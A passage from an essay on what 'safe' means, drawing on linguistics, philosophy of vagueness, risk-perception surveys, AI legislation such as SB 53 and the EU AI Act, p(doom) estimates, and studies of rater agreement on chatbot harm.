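It is also easier to get evidence that a thing is unsafe than that it is safe, though a single accident often isn't enough. A child may cut herself on a shovel through bad luck, even if the probability of a cut is within the threshold. People usually show that a thing is unsafe by finding how it will hurt somebody, as with the nail. Showing that the probability of harm is low takes longer. If a shovel had exactly a one-in-1,000 chance of injuring a child on any given day, there would still be about a 5% chance of no injuries in 3,000 days. A family that has used a shovel for one summer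 without injury has learned that it isn't very dangerous, but has learned little about small risks.

Linguists have found the same pattern in how people use pairs of opposites. *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives* (Rotstein and Winter, 2004) reports the linguist Yoon's earlier observation about toys in a nursery. The answer to "Are the toys dirty?" is yes even when only some of them are, but the answer to "Are the toys clean?" is yes only when all of them are. The paper also cites the linguists Antje Rossdeutscher and Hans Kamp, who observe that a man is healthy only if all the parts of his body are, while one sick organ makes him sick.

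In *A Typology of Multidimensional Adjectives* (2013), the linguist Galit Sassoon argued that people normally take "healthy" to mean healthy in every relevant respect, and "sick" to mean sick in at least one. Phrases with "except" help show this difference, because an exception needs a general claim. A doctor can say that a patient is healthy except for his blood pressure, but "sick except for his blood pressure" sounds odd. "Safe" works like "healthy" in this way. A playground can be safe except for the swing, but calling it "dangerous except for the swing" suggests that everything else there is dangerous.

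Some experimental evidence supports treating the dimensions of such words as separate items on a list. *Discrete dimension accessibility in multidimensional concepts* reports an experiment in which 42 adult Hebrew speakers rated the acceptability of phrases that count a concept's dimensions, such as "safe in most respects" in English. For nouns, ratings were higher for artefacts and social roles than for biological kinds. For adjectives, they stayed high. The experiment was small and in one language, but it suggests that the list in the schema reflects how people understand these words.

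### "Safe" as the absence of danger

Rotstein and Winter class "safe" with "clean", "healthy" and "dry" as **total adjectives**, which describe the lack of something. Their opposites, "dangerous", "dirty", "sick" and "wet", are **partial adjectives**, which describe its presence. A clean knife is free of dirt, but a dirty knife may still have clean patches. Similarly, a safe road has no danger, at least by the measure that matters to the speaker, and a dangerous road has some.

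The word "almost" helps to tell the two classes apart. A towel can be wet but almost dry, and a glass can be dirty but almost clean, but it sounds contradictory to say that a towel is dry but almost wet. "Safe" behaves like "dry" and "clean". As a flood goes down, a river crossing may be dangerous but almost safe, but it is hard to make sense of "safe but almost dangerous". Rotstein and Winter explain this with a scale of danger that starts at zero. A thing is safe only if its danger is zero, so it can be close to zero and still be dangerous.

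Other linguists have looked for scales with end points by testing which words can modify an adjective. In about 100 million words of British English, Kennedy and McNally (2005) found "well protected" 58 times and "very protected" twice, but "very surprised" 151 times and "well surprised" never. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, they argue that such preferences depend partly on whether the adjective's scale has a top or a bottom.

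"Slightly" and "completely" are the most useful modifiers for working out what "safe" means. "Completely" normally goes with an adjective whose scale has an endpoint, so a glass can be completely full but a man can't be completely tall. "Slightly" goes with an adjective that applies once there is any amount of something. People say "slightly dangerous" and "completely safe", while "slightly safe" and "completely dangerous" sound odd. This fits a scale of danger that starts at zero and has no maximum, where "safe" means zero danger.

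Kennedy and McNally contrast two ways of deciding when an adjective applies. With **relative adjectives**, such as "tall" and "expensive", speakers compare a thing with others of its kind. The Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap in a conversation about space missions, but very expensive in one about things called Pathfinder, which might include compasses and mountain bikes. With **absolute adjectives**, such as "empty", speakers need no such comparison, because a thing is empty when it has nothing in it.

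"Safe" looks more absolute than relative. If every saw in a workshop has cut off someone's finger, the least dangerous one still isn't safe. But the comparison class has some influence. Someone who recommends a safe motorcycle is probably comparing it with other motorcycles, not with buses.

In *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*, Sassoon argues that linguists who apply these tests have to allow for the several ways in which people can interpret an adjective. For example, a speaker who calls a building "completely safe" may mean that it poses zero danger, or that it is safe in every respect, including the wiring and the stairs. The phrase could sound natural because of the second reading, even if nobody thinks that zero danger is possible. So the test with "completely" supports the claim that "safe" covers a list of harms at least as well as it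 supports the claim that "safe" means zero danger.

The schema also slightly oversimplifies the opposite of "safe". Rotstein and Winter describe a bumpy road that is "certainly not safe" but that a careful driver could manage, and they let a speaker call it "almost dangerous", so the road is neither safe nor dangerous. In the schema, "unsafe" means "not safe", so this road is unsafe, and a speaker can keep the stronger word "dangerous" for worse roads. Listeners may not make this distinction. In experiments with similar words, Alexandropoulou and Gotzner, in *Negation, polarity and scale structure*, found that participants who read that something was "not clean" took it to be dirty. If "safe" works the same way, an engineer who cautiously says that a bridge is "not safe" may alarm people more than she intended.

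### Is anything safe, then?

If "safe" means free of danger, probably nothing is safe. A pillow can suffocate a baby, and people have choked on grapes. Yet people call pillows and grapes safe all the time, and it would be surprising if they were always wrong.

The philosopher Peter Unger accepted a conclusion of this kind about the word "flat" in *Ignorance* (1975). He argued that if a surface really is flat, no surface can be flatter. But a microscope shows bumps on even the smoothest table, and for almost any surface there is, or could be, a flatter one. He concluded that hardly anything is flat. A sceptic about safety can argue in the same way that a beach isn't safe, because nothing can be safer than something that is safe, and a paddling pool with a lifeguard beside it is safer than the beach.

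David Lewis answered Unger in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). He thought that the context of a conversation sets how precise people have to be. When somebody calls a pavement flat, its small bumps don't count. When Unger then says that a desk is flatter than the pavement, he makes them count, and the other people usually go along with him. The pavement isn't flat by the new standard, but this doesn't show that the first speaker was wrong. By the earlier standard, the pavement was flat and the desk was no flatter, because the bumps were too small to matter.

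The same reply works for "safe". A mother tells her son that the beach is safe, and what she says is true if the sea is calm and the family stays in shallow water. Her brother-in-law asks whether she can rule out lightning. She can't, and it now feels wrong to repeat that the beach is safe. He has lowered the threshold of acceptable risk during the conversation, without finding any danger that she overlooked.

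Lewis noticed that raising the level of precision is easier than lowering it. This may be why the person who mentions the most remote danger often has the advantage in arguments about safety. But his reply doesn't let speakers choose any threshold they like. The mother was right only because her listeners had roughly the same threshold in mind. If she had privately decided that one drowning a week was acceptable, she couldn't have defended herself by saying that this was her context.

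Rotstein and Winter build some of this flexibility into their account by saying that a thing is safe if its danger is no greater than the "zero degree of danger" in the given context. They model this on the linguist D. A. Cruse's observation that a knife clean enough for a kitchen may not be clean enough for surgery. The knife carries the same bacteria in both places, but they matter only in surgery. On this view, people who call a beach with a tiny risk safe are still respecting the word's meaning. They count the risk as nothing for present purposes, which is what it means for the risk to be below t(h).

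### What people do with the word

Linguists' examples come mostly from their own sense of what sounds right, with some help from informants. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, instead studied how people use the nouns "risk", "safety" and "security" and the adjectives "risky", "safe" and "secure" in everyday language. They coded the words and grammatical constructions that surround each word to build its "behavioural profile", then compared the six profiles.

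They found that "safe" and "safety" have several common senses, as do "secure", "security" and "risk", and concluded that it would be extremely difficult to give these words a single unified definition. Specialists' distinctions between risk, safety and security only partly matched everyday use. These findings give Fauconnier and Turner a different kind of support, but they also make it unlikely that the schema captures every use of "safe". A safe catch in cricket or a safe appointment by a manager doesn't obviously involve comparing anything with a threshold for harm.

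Specialists mostly define "risk" as a quantity, but Boholm and colleagues found that numerical meanings are rare in everyday language. Their finding is about "risk", but it is also a reason for caution about the numbers in the schema. When a father says that a rope swing is safe, he thinks a bad fall is unlikely enough, but he hasn't estimated P(h | x, U) precisely and couldn't give a value for t(h). The schema describes what his judgement depends on, but its symbols make the judgement look more exact than it is. A rough judgement is enough for most purposes, because the risk from most rope swings is well above or well below any threshold a sensible parent would choose.

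The fourth finding is that people often use "safe", "secure" and "risky" in the comparative, as in "safer" and "riskier". This is harder to fit with the idea that "safe" means free of danger, because "safer" would be useless if safety didn't come in degrees. Boholm and colleagues take the finding as evidence against all-or-nothing interpretations of these words.

The finding counts against Unger's version of an absolute word, on which nothing can be safer than something that is safe. It is less of a problem for Rotstein and Winter. On their account danger comes in degrees, so people can call the less dangerous of two roads safer even if neither is safe. They also accept comparisons between things that both pass. Cruse had put everything clean at a single point on the scale, and they object that a red towel can be cleaner than a blue one when both are clean. In the schema, two cars can both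 be within the threshold for every harm, and "safer" describes the one further below it.

It would count strongly against the absolute reading if people called something safe merely because it was safer than the alternatives. Counting uses of "safer" can't show that they do, because a campaign for "safer streets" doesn't imply that the streets are safe now or will be when the campaign is over.

Another limit of the schema is that it doesn't always determine which of two things is safer, because each may be worse for a different harm on the list. If an electric blanket carries a greater risk of fire and a hot-water bottle carries a greater risk of scalds, a shopper can only say which is safer by deciding how many scalds are as bad as a fire. He can still call both safe if both are within their thresholds, and he may find that easier than comparing them.

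### When two people fill the gaps differently

People who call something safe usually have a rough, unstated criterion in mind, and their listeners can usually infer it from the setting. But speaker and listener can misunderstand each other, because each fills in the missing details without knowing what the other has assumed.

A hiker who reaches a mountain lake might ask a local man whether the water is safe. He has swum there since he was a boy and knows that there are no currents, so he says yes. She fills her bottle and is ill for a week. Both understand the word "safe", and they have the same lake and the same person in mind, but he is thinking of swimming and she is thinking of drinking. His answer is true for swimming but false for drinking. She could have avoided the misunderstanding by asking whether the water was safe to drink.

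A disagreement over the threshold is harder to notice. Suppose the hiker does want to swim, and asks the same man. He is a strong swimmer and doesn't mind cold water that would exhaust most people after ten minutes. She has a nine-year-old with her. This time they have the same use and the same harm in mind, so asking "safe to swim?" wouldn't reveal that their thresholds differ. She would have to ask whether he would let a child of that age swim there, or how long people normally stay in.

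The label "dolphin-safe" shows the same thing on a larger scale. In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and some crews chase the dolphins, net both together and then release the dolphins. Under American rules, tuna caught this way can't carry the label. Mexico, whose fleet used this method with observers on board, challenged the rules at the World Trade Organization in 2008. It favoured a test based on whether the observers saw any dolphins die or suffer serious injury. The American side argued that the chase itself harms dolphins, for example by separating calves from their mothers, and that observers can't see all of this harm. The two sides disagreed about which harms should count in deciding whether tuna was dolphin-safe. A shopper who sees only the label can't tell which harms it covers, and may well have different ones in mind.

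## How much can shared judgements of catastrophic harm settle?

Two people who fill in the missing details of "safe" differently can still reach the same verdict. One walker may tolerate ten times as much risk as another, but both will turn back from a footbridge that is swaying and dropping bolts into the river. benwr relied on such agreement in the 99% example, and philosophers who study vagueness have a theory that makes the argument precise.

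### True on every sharpening

The theory, called **supervaluationism**, starts from the fact that people could make a vague word exact in many ways. They could define a child as anyone under 12, or anyone under 14. Both definitions respect the clear cases, so both are admissible sharpenings, while a cutoff at 60 is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that supervaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true on every admissible sharpening. "This five-year-old is a child" is therefore true. "This 13-year-old is a child" is true if the cutoff is 14 but false if it is 12, so supervaluationists say it is neither true nor false.

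The same method works for "unsafe". Take a single harm, mass death, and suppose that competent speakers could set the threshold at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. These numbers are invented, but they show how the theory sorts three imaginary systems:

| Yearly chance of causing mass death | Threshold 1 in 1,000,000 | Threshold 1 in 10,000 | Threshold 1 in 100 | "The system is unsafe" |
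|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | true |
| 1 in 100,000 | unsafe | within threshold | within threshold | neither true nor false |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | within threshold | within threshold | within threshold | false, as far as mass death goes |

Only the highest and lowest admissible thresholds affect whether the system counts as unsafe. If its yearly chance of causing mass death is above the highest threshold, "the system is unsafe" is true. If that chance is no higher than the lowest threshold, the statement is false with respect to this one harm. In between, the system is a borderline case.

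This supports most of what benwr's 99% example needs. Something that reliably kills nearly everything has a p close to 1, so it is unsafe on every sharpening unless someone who understands the word "safe" could accept near-certain mass death. The speakers don't have to pick a threshold or even have similar ones. In the table, the most tolerant speaker accepts 10,000 times as much risk as the strictest, but they still agree about the system with a risk of 1 in 10.

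It also supports Manheim in part, because the ordinary meaning of "unsafe" won't settle whether the system at 1 in 100,000 is "really" unsafe. Two people arguing about that would do better to agree on a threshold.

Some claims about borderline systems are still settled. The system at 1 in 100,000 and a similar one at 1 in 5,000 are each safe on some of the three thresholds and unsafe on others. But "if the riskier one is safe, so is the other" is true on every sharpening. A regulator who approved the riskier system and banned the other for its risk of mass death would be making a mistake, wherever the threshold was.

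When nobody has worked out a system's risk, people lack information, as may have been the case with the refrigerant gas. Further tests on an unfamiliar AI model might reveal that its yearly chance of causing mass death is 1 in 10. More testing would not help with the system at 1 in 100,000, because everybody already knows its risk.

### Is there an exact line?

Supervaluationism has an awkward consequence for a row of systems, each very slightly riskier than the one before, with risks running from 1 in 10,000,000 up to 1 in 10. Each sharpening of "safe" puts the last safe system at exactly one place in the row. The supervaluationist therefore has to call "there is a last safe system in this row" true, although no particular system is the last safe one on every sharpening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes supervaluationists who are pressed on this point as adding, unofficially,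 that they don't mean there really is a sharp line. Critics reasonably ask why anyone should trust the other statements the theory counts as true if its defenders have to take this one back.

The objection matters most to someone looking for the limit. A government told that "there is an exact limit" might pay engineers to discover it, though they could only choose one. The objection has less force against the verdict on the system at 1 in 10, because every sharpening agrees about that particular system, not just about the existence of some system or other.

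That verdict does not depend on supervaluationism either. Epistemicists, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, think that vague words have sharp boundaries but that nobody can know where they are. They can still say that something that kills nearly everyone is unsafe, because it lies far beyond any plausible boundary for "safe".

The more practical worry is which thresholds belong on the list. It is unclear whether 1 in 50 is admissible, or 1 in 5. If some competent speakers could accept 1 in 5, the system at 1 in 10 becomes a borderline case after all. "Admissible" is itself vague, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. This is a problem for the other side too, because if "vague" is vague, Frege's complaint that vague words are incoherent also applies to "vague", a word the complaint depends on. Philosophers can't work out by reflection alone how far speakers agree, but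 psychologists have asked speakers directly.

### What people dread

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The groups were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a club for business and professional people, and 15 experts in risk assessment. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it 20th.

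The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths in a typical year fairly closely. The League members and students also thought nuclear power killed few people in a typical year, fewer than anything else on the list, but they feared how many it might kill in a bad year.

Slovic described a larger set of ratings, covering 81 hazards, in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Several qualities that people attributed to hazards tended to go together: dread, lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Slovic called this combination "dread risk". The more of it people saw in a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more they wanted the government to regulate it.

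This supports benwr's idea that the prospect of catastrophe affects many people in a similar way, but it doesn't show that they share a threshold. The League members and the experts could agree that a reactor disaster would be terrible, and that such disasters had killed few people so far, and still disagree about how risky nuclear power was.

### How many people think extinction would be bad?

Human extinction looks like the clearest available case of catastrophic harm. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether it would be bad or not bad, and 78% said it would be bad. That is a large majority, but calling it "almost everyone" would overstate it.

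More recent figures are a little lower. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two American samples and a Chinese one about humans going extinct in the next 100 years. Between 66% and 70% called this bad, between 6% and 9% called it good, and the rest said it was neither.

These answers don't count directly against benwr, because survey participants were asked whether extinction is bad, not whether something that causes it is unsafe. People can think the planet would be better off without humans and still call a machine that kills humans unsafe. "Extinction" can also mean that a species dies out without any killing, because too few of its members have children, although most of the participants whom Coleman and colleagues asked about this had assumed a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering.

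In another study, Schubert and colleagues stated explicitly that the catastrophes would kill people. They asked 257 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. As expected, 83% ranked no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last. Only 66% of 99 Oxford students given the same task did so. Some participants may have misread the task, and others may have thought that total extinction had some merit.

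The researchers then asked the 213 British participants who had given the expected ranking which is greater, the difference between nobody dying and 80% dying, or the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying. The question comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the second difference was greater because survivors could rebuild civilisation, while extinction would end the human future. Only 23% agreed with him, and 19% did in a similar American sample.

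But the answer depended heavily on what the researchers told people. Among British participants who gave the expected ranking, 44% thought the step from 80% to 100% was the bigger one when the victims were zebras. The figure was 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and 50% when the researchers reminded participants of the long-term consequences. It rose to 77%, in agreement with Parfit, when they told participants that survivors would have a long future better than today in every way.

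This disagreement doesn't affect whether the extreme case counts as "unsafe", since both sides think that killing 80% of people is dreadful and that killing everyone is worse. It does affect the threshold for acceptable risk. If extinction is far worse than any catastrophe with survivors, it makes sense to accept only a far smaller chance of it. Someone who mainly counts the dead would use nearly the same threshold for both.

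### What chance would the public accept?

Few surveys include a question about a threshold, and the existing answers conflict. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) puts the risk of death in aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and says that experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher.

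Agreement of 94% is about as close to unanimity as surveys get, but it is less clear what the Australians agreed on, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If each chatbot conversation counts as one, and people hold a billion a day, a risk of 1 in 30 million per conversation would mean about 33 deaths a day, or 12,000 a year, which is 80 times as many as in aviation. Matching aviation's total of 150 deaths a year would require a much lower risk per conversation.

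The comparison also mixes steady losses with a small chance of catastrophe. Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, which roughly matches Noetel's picture of five large airliners crashing every day. A yearly chance of about 1 in 13,000 of killing all eight billion people gives the same average, but in most years nobody would die. The participants who wanted AI to be as safe as flying may not have been thinking about that kind of risk.

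Coleman and colleagues got much higher numbers when they asked instead how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the very highest priority for governments and society. The median answer was 30% in an American sample of 185 people and 40% in a Chinese sample of 143. If those were the thresholds for "unsafe", a system with a 1 in 10 chance of causing human extinction would not count as unsafe.

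The probability at which people would make preventing extinction the top priority is almost certainly not the probability below which they would call the risk safe. A family can put the mortgage ahead of the faulty wiring without thinking the wiring is safe. People's figures also change easily. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median figure for human extinction was 9.5% in that group and 20% in the other. The extra question didn't change how participants ranked extinction against healthcare or education. Since one question halved the median, participants probably didn't have an exact threshold in mind beforehand.

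*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what the highest probability of an AI catastrophe is that a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. On this framing, the threshold depends on the benefit as well as the harm. This fits ordinary practice, since patients accept risks from chemotherapy that they wouldn't accept from cough medicine. Disagreement about how much good AI will do therefore gives people another reason to set different thresholds.

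### Where lawmakers put the number

Lawmakers have to choose one precise meaning for "catastrophic." California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder.

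The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act into line with California's wording and its figure of more than 50 people. The change was reasonable because it gave companies two similar laws to follow, but it wasn't based on any discovery about what "catastrophic" means.

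The European Union's AI Act has no casualty figure. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act does set a threshold for computing power, and presumes that a model is this capable if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The amount of computation is easier to check than a possible future death toll, but it doesn't measure harm directly.

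Suppose a chatbot contributes to several hundred suicides over five years, each in a different household. The total is far above 50, but the deaths didn't result from a single incident, so they wouldn't meet the California or New York definition. The European definition mentions public health and doesn't require a single incident, so the deaths fit it more easily, at least if the chatbot runs on one of the most capable models.

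None of the three laws gives a probability. California's "foreseeable and material" rules out far-fetched risks, but a judge could read it as 1 in 100 or as 1 in 10,000. SB 53 leaves the biggest developers to define their own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. So lawmakers have fixed how bad the harm must be and left its likelihood vague, while the table of invented thresholds did the opposite. An exact version needs both numbers:

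x is unsafe if P(x harms more than N people in one incident within a year) > t.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 60 people, and no chance of anything worse. If t is 1 in 10,000, the system is unsafe when N is 50 but within the threshold when N is 100. If t is 1 in 1,000, it is within the threshold for both values of N.

The legal figures, such as fifty people, are also far below the catastrophes in the surveys. Hardly anyone would call an AI system safe if it killed 40 people in one incident, yet the incident would fall short of both American figures unless it also caused serious injuries to others or enormous damage. The legislators were deciding when a developer has certain duties, which didn't require them to capture the ordinary meaning of "unsafe".

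### Same catastrophe, different odds

People who agree on the harm and the threshold can still disagree about whether a particular AI system is safe, because they may disagree about how likely it is to cause the harm. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Both men appear to understand "unsafe" in the normal way, but they would still reach opposite verdicts under any of the three invented thresholds.

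Other estimates fall almost everywhere in between. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question before the event started. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not typical, so the Harvard figure reflects who came more than it reflects the risk. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% of 3,543 Australian respondents thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023.

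Field found that the experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading more might make them worry more, or people who already worry might be more likely to read about the subject. It is hard to tell which from a survey taken at one time.

The estimates are hard to use even when the speaker gives a precise figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the heads of several leading AI companies have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25% in interviews. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years means a yearly chance of about 1.05%, just above the highest threshold in the table. Over 75 years, it means a yearly chance of about 1 in 700, which is above two of the thresholds and within the third. A person who says "10%" without giving a period could therefore be describing something that is unsafe on every sharpening or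 a borderline case. The estimates are also for AI as a whole, so they don't show how much risk any one product adds.

### When the harm is milder

Most disputes over whether a chatbot is safe are about whether it should have given someone a piece of advice or told a joke about a religion, not about extinction. Researchers have measured agreement on such questions by asking many people to judge the same material.

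*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), an early large study, used 350 short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. After careless raters were removed, each conversation had judgements from 104 Americans, whereas most projects use three to five raters. Each rater answered 16 questions on subjects from serious harm to bias, misinformation and the promotion of brands. A single "yes" made that rater's overall rating of the conversation unsafe. Just over 60% of the overall ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

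The company's own safety specialists had labelled the same conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the specialists said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The specialists may have spotted dangers that the raters missed, or they may have been applying company policy. For example, a chatbot that praises a brand of shoes breaks a policy, but most people wouldn't consider it unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of opinion from careless rating and badly designed questions.

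Judgements of harm depend partly on who the raters are. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had people judge images that AI systems generated from written prompts, then simulated a company drawing small panels of raters from one group or another. Panels of the youngest adults caught more bias violations than panels of older adults. But differences between raters can matter much less than differences in the material they rate. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The content of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' backgrounds and personalities explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits.

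Li and colleagues found that agreement fell as harms became milder, then rose again for plainly harmless requests, such as asking for the weather forecast. They had an AI model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, on a scale from completely harmless to unmistakably harmful, and then selected 150 of these prompts. People disagreed most about those from just below the middle of the scale to fairly near the top. One example was a question about which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm, which a student might ask for an essay and a person in danger might ask for another reason.

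The study provides limited evidence about the extremes because the researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. Only one or two of the 150 prompts (about 1%) came from each end of the scale. Participants also rated requests rather than a chatbot's replies. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if "harmful" is a vague word with clear cases at both ends.

A similar choice of material probably explains some of the low agreement in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) too. The paper reports a score of 0.55 for pairs of people who classified prompts by how harmful they were, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The prompts were ones that a good automatic filter had got wrong, so anybody would have found many of them difficult. The score therefore doesn't show that people disagree this much about chatbots in general.

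Professional training doesn't remove the disagreement. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's replies were in simulated conversations. Two clinicians who rated the same reply agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.41. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) had ten clinicians use written criteria to assess conversations like those troubled teenagers have with chatbots, after two practice sessions together. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement score was 0.55. They disagreed mostly about whether a criterion applied to the conversation at all.

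Clinicians agreed more when the subject was suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six of them used a detailed scoring guide to judge how chatbots handled users at risk, and their agreement score was 0.77. Suicide is the gravest harm in any of these studies, so the score may be a sign that people agree more when more is at stake. It may equally be the result of a good scoring guide, or of the six meeting regularly to check that they were using it in the same way. The studies also use different measures of agreement, which makes the gap between 0.55 and 0.77 hard to interpret.

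### A floor that is easy to clear

The most widely shared judgement is that something which kills nearly everyone is unsafe, and this sets a minimum standard for any safe system. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, has pointed out that the standard is low, since developers could already meet it when he wrote, with systems that were never going to destroy the world. He thinks the hard part is building a system that meets it and is also powerful enough to matter.

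Soares was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. He defines an AGI as safe if its release has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Most people will find this absurd. The definition counts a system with a 40% chance of killing a billion people as safe, but that system is unsafe on every threshold in the table and on any other that a sensible speaker would propose.

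Soares's definition makes more sense as a replacement for the ordinary word, of the kind Carnap described. Soares expects that an AGI built with present methods would kill everyone, so he would see reducing the chance of disaster to a half as the big achievement. He thinks researchers who managed this with a useful system would find it fairly easy to reduce the risk much further. He doesn't ask for proof or certainty, which he doubts anyone could have about such systems. His colleagues can use the word this way among themselves, as long as nobody tells the public that an AGI is "safe" without giving the definition.

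Products that people use today can do serious harm without causing a catastrophe, so agreeing that catastrophic harm is unsafe doesn't settle whether they are safe. In the study of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, the clinicians chose "high potential for harm" for 24% of their ratings, although none of those chatbots had caused a global catastrophe.

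## Does writing down a criterion settle whether a thing is safe?

A food company can't use agreement about catastrophes to decide whether it may sell a new sweetener, nor can an inspector use it to decide whether the air in a workshop is fit to breathe. Somebody has to write down what "safe" requires in such cases. Regulators and engineers have been doing this for decades, and their definitions settle some questions and leave others open.

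### Definitions with a blank in them

William Lowrance, an American scientist who wrote about public policy, gave a much-quoted definition of safety in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976): a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. He wanted to separate measuring a risk from judging whether it is acceptable, which are easy to confuse. Measuring a risk is scientific work, such as counting how many ladders collapse and how badly their users get hurt. Judging whether that risk is acceptable is a personal or political decision that measurement can't settle.

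The people who write product standards use a similar definition. Guide 51, joint safety guidance for them from two international standards organisations (ISO/IEC, 1990), defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Keyence, a maker of industrial sensors, attributes a slightly different wording to the guide on its web page *Risk and Safety*, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

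Neither wording sets a threshold for how much risk is too much. The IEC, one of the two organisations, gives almost the same definition in its glossary for electrical energy storage systems, such as large banks of batteries, and adds that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". A battery engineer using this definition therefore has to find a threshold elsewhere.

In a note to Guide 51's 1990 definition of "safety", ISO/IEC told standard writers that they needn't use the word as a descriptive adjective where another word already describes the function, because it "conveys no useful extra information". This advice is about names, since a buyer learns no more from "safety helmet" than from "protective helmet". ISO/IEC had just defined "safety", so it can hardly have thought the word meaningless, even if the advice seems to help the word's critics.

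American food law gives a more complete criterion. Under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations, an additive is safe if there is "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that it isn't harmful under its intended conditions of use. The regulations state that nobody can prove any substance absolutely harmless. Unless the evidence justifies a different limit, people may consume at most a hundredth of the largest amount that didn't harm animals. If that amount is 200 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight in rats, the limit for people is 2 milligrams per kilogram, or 120 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram adult.

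Congress set a stricter test for cancer, under which an additive that causes it in people or animals doesn't count as safe at any dose. In January 2025 the FDA applied the equivalent rule for colourings to the dye Red No. 3, which had caused cancer in male rats, and withdrew its approval for use in food. The agency also said that the evidence did not support claims that the dye puts people at risk. So Red No. 3 fails the written criterion but may still be harmless to people who eat it.

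### One in a billion and one in a thousand

In 1980, the US Supreme Court had to interpret "safe" in a dispute over benzene, which causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It argued that nobody knew of a harmless level for a substance that causes cancer, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

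Justice John Paul Stevens replied in the leading opinion that "safe" is not the equivalent of "risk-free". He noted that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. OSHA therefore had to show first that the old limit left workers with a significant risk, and it hadn't. The Court threw out the new limit, five to four. Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that Congress had written no such requirement into the law.

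Stevens used two examples to explain what he meant by a significant risk. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of giving someone fatal cancer, the risk clearly wouldn't be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that contained 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and do something about it.

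The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens did not say where to draw the line between them. His examples, like the invented thresholds for mass death, settle the clear cases but not the ones in between. He accepted that OSHA would have to draw that line largely on policy grounds, although it needed evidence for its estimate of the risk.

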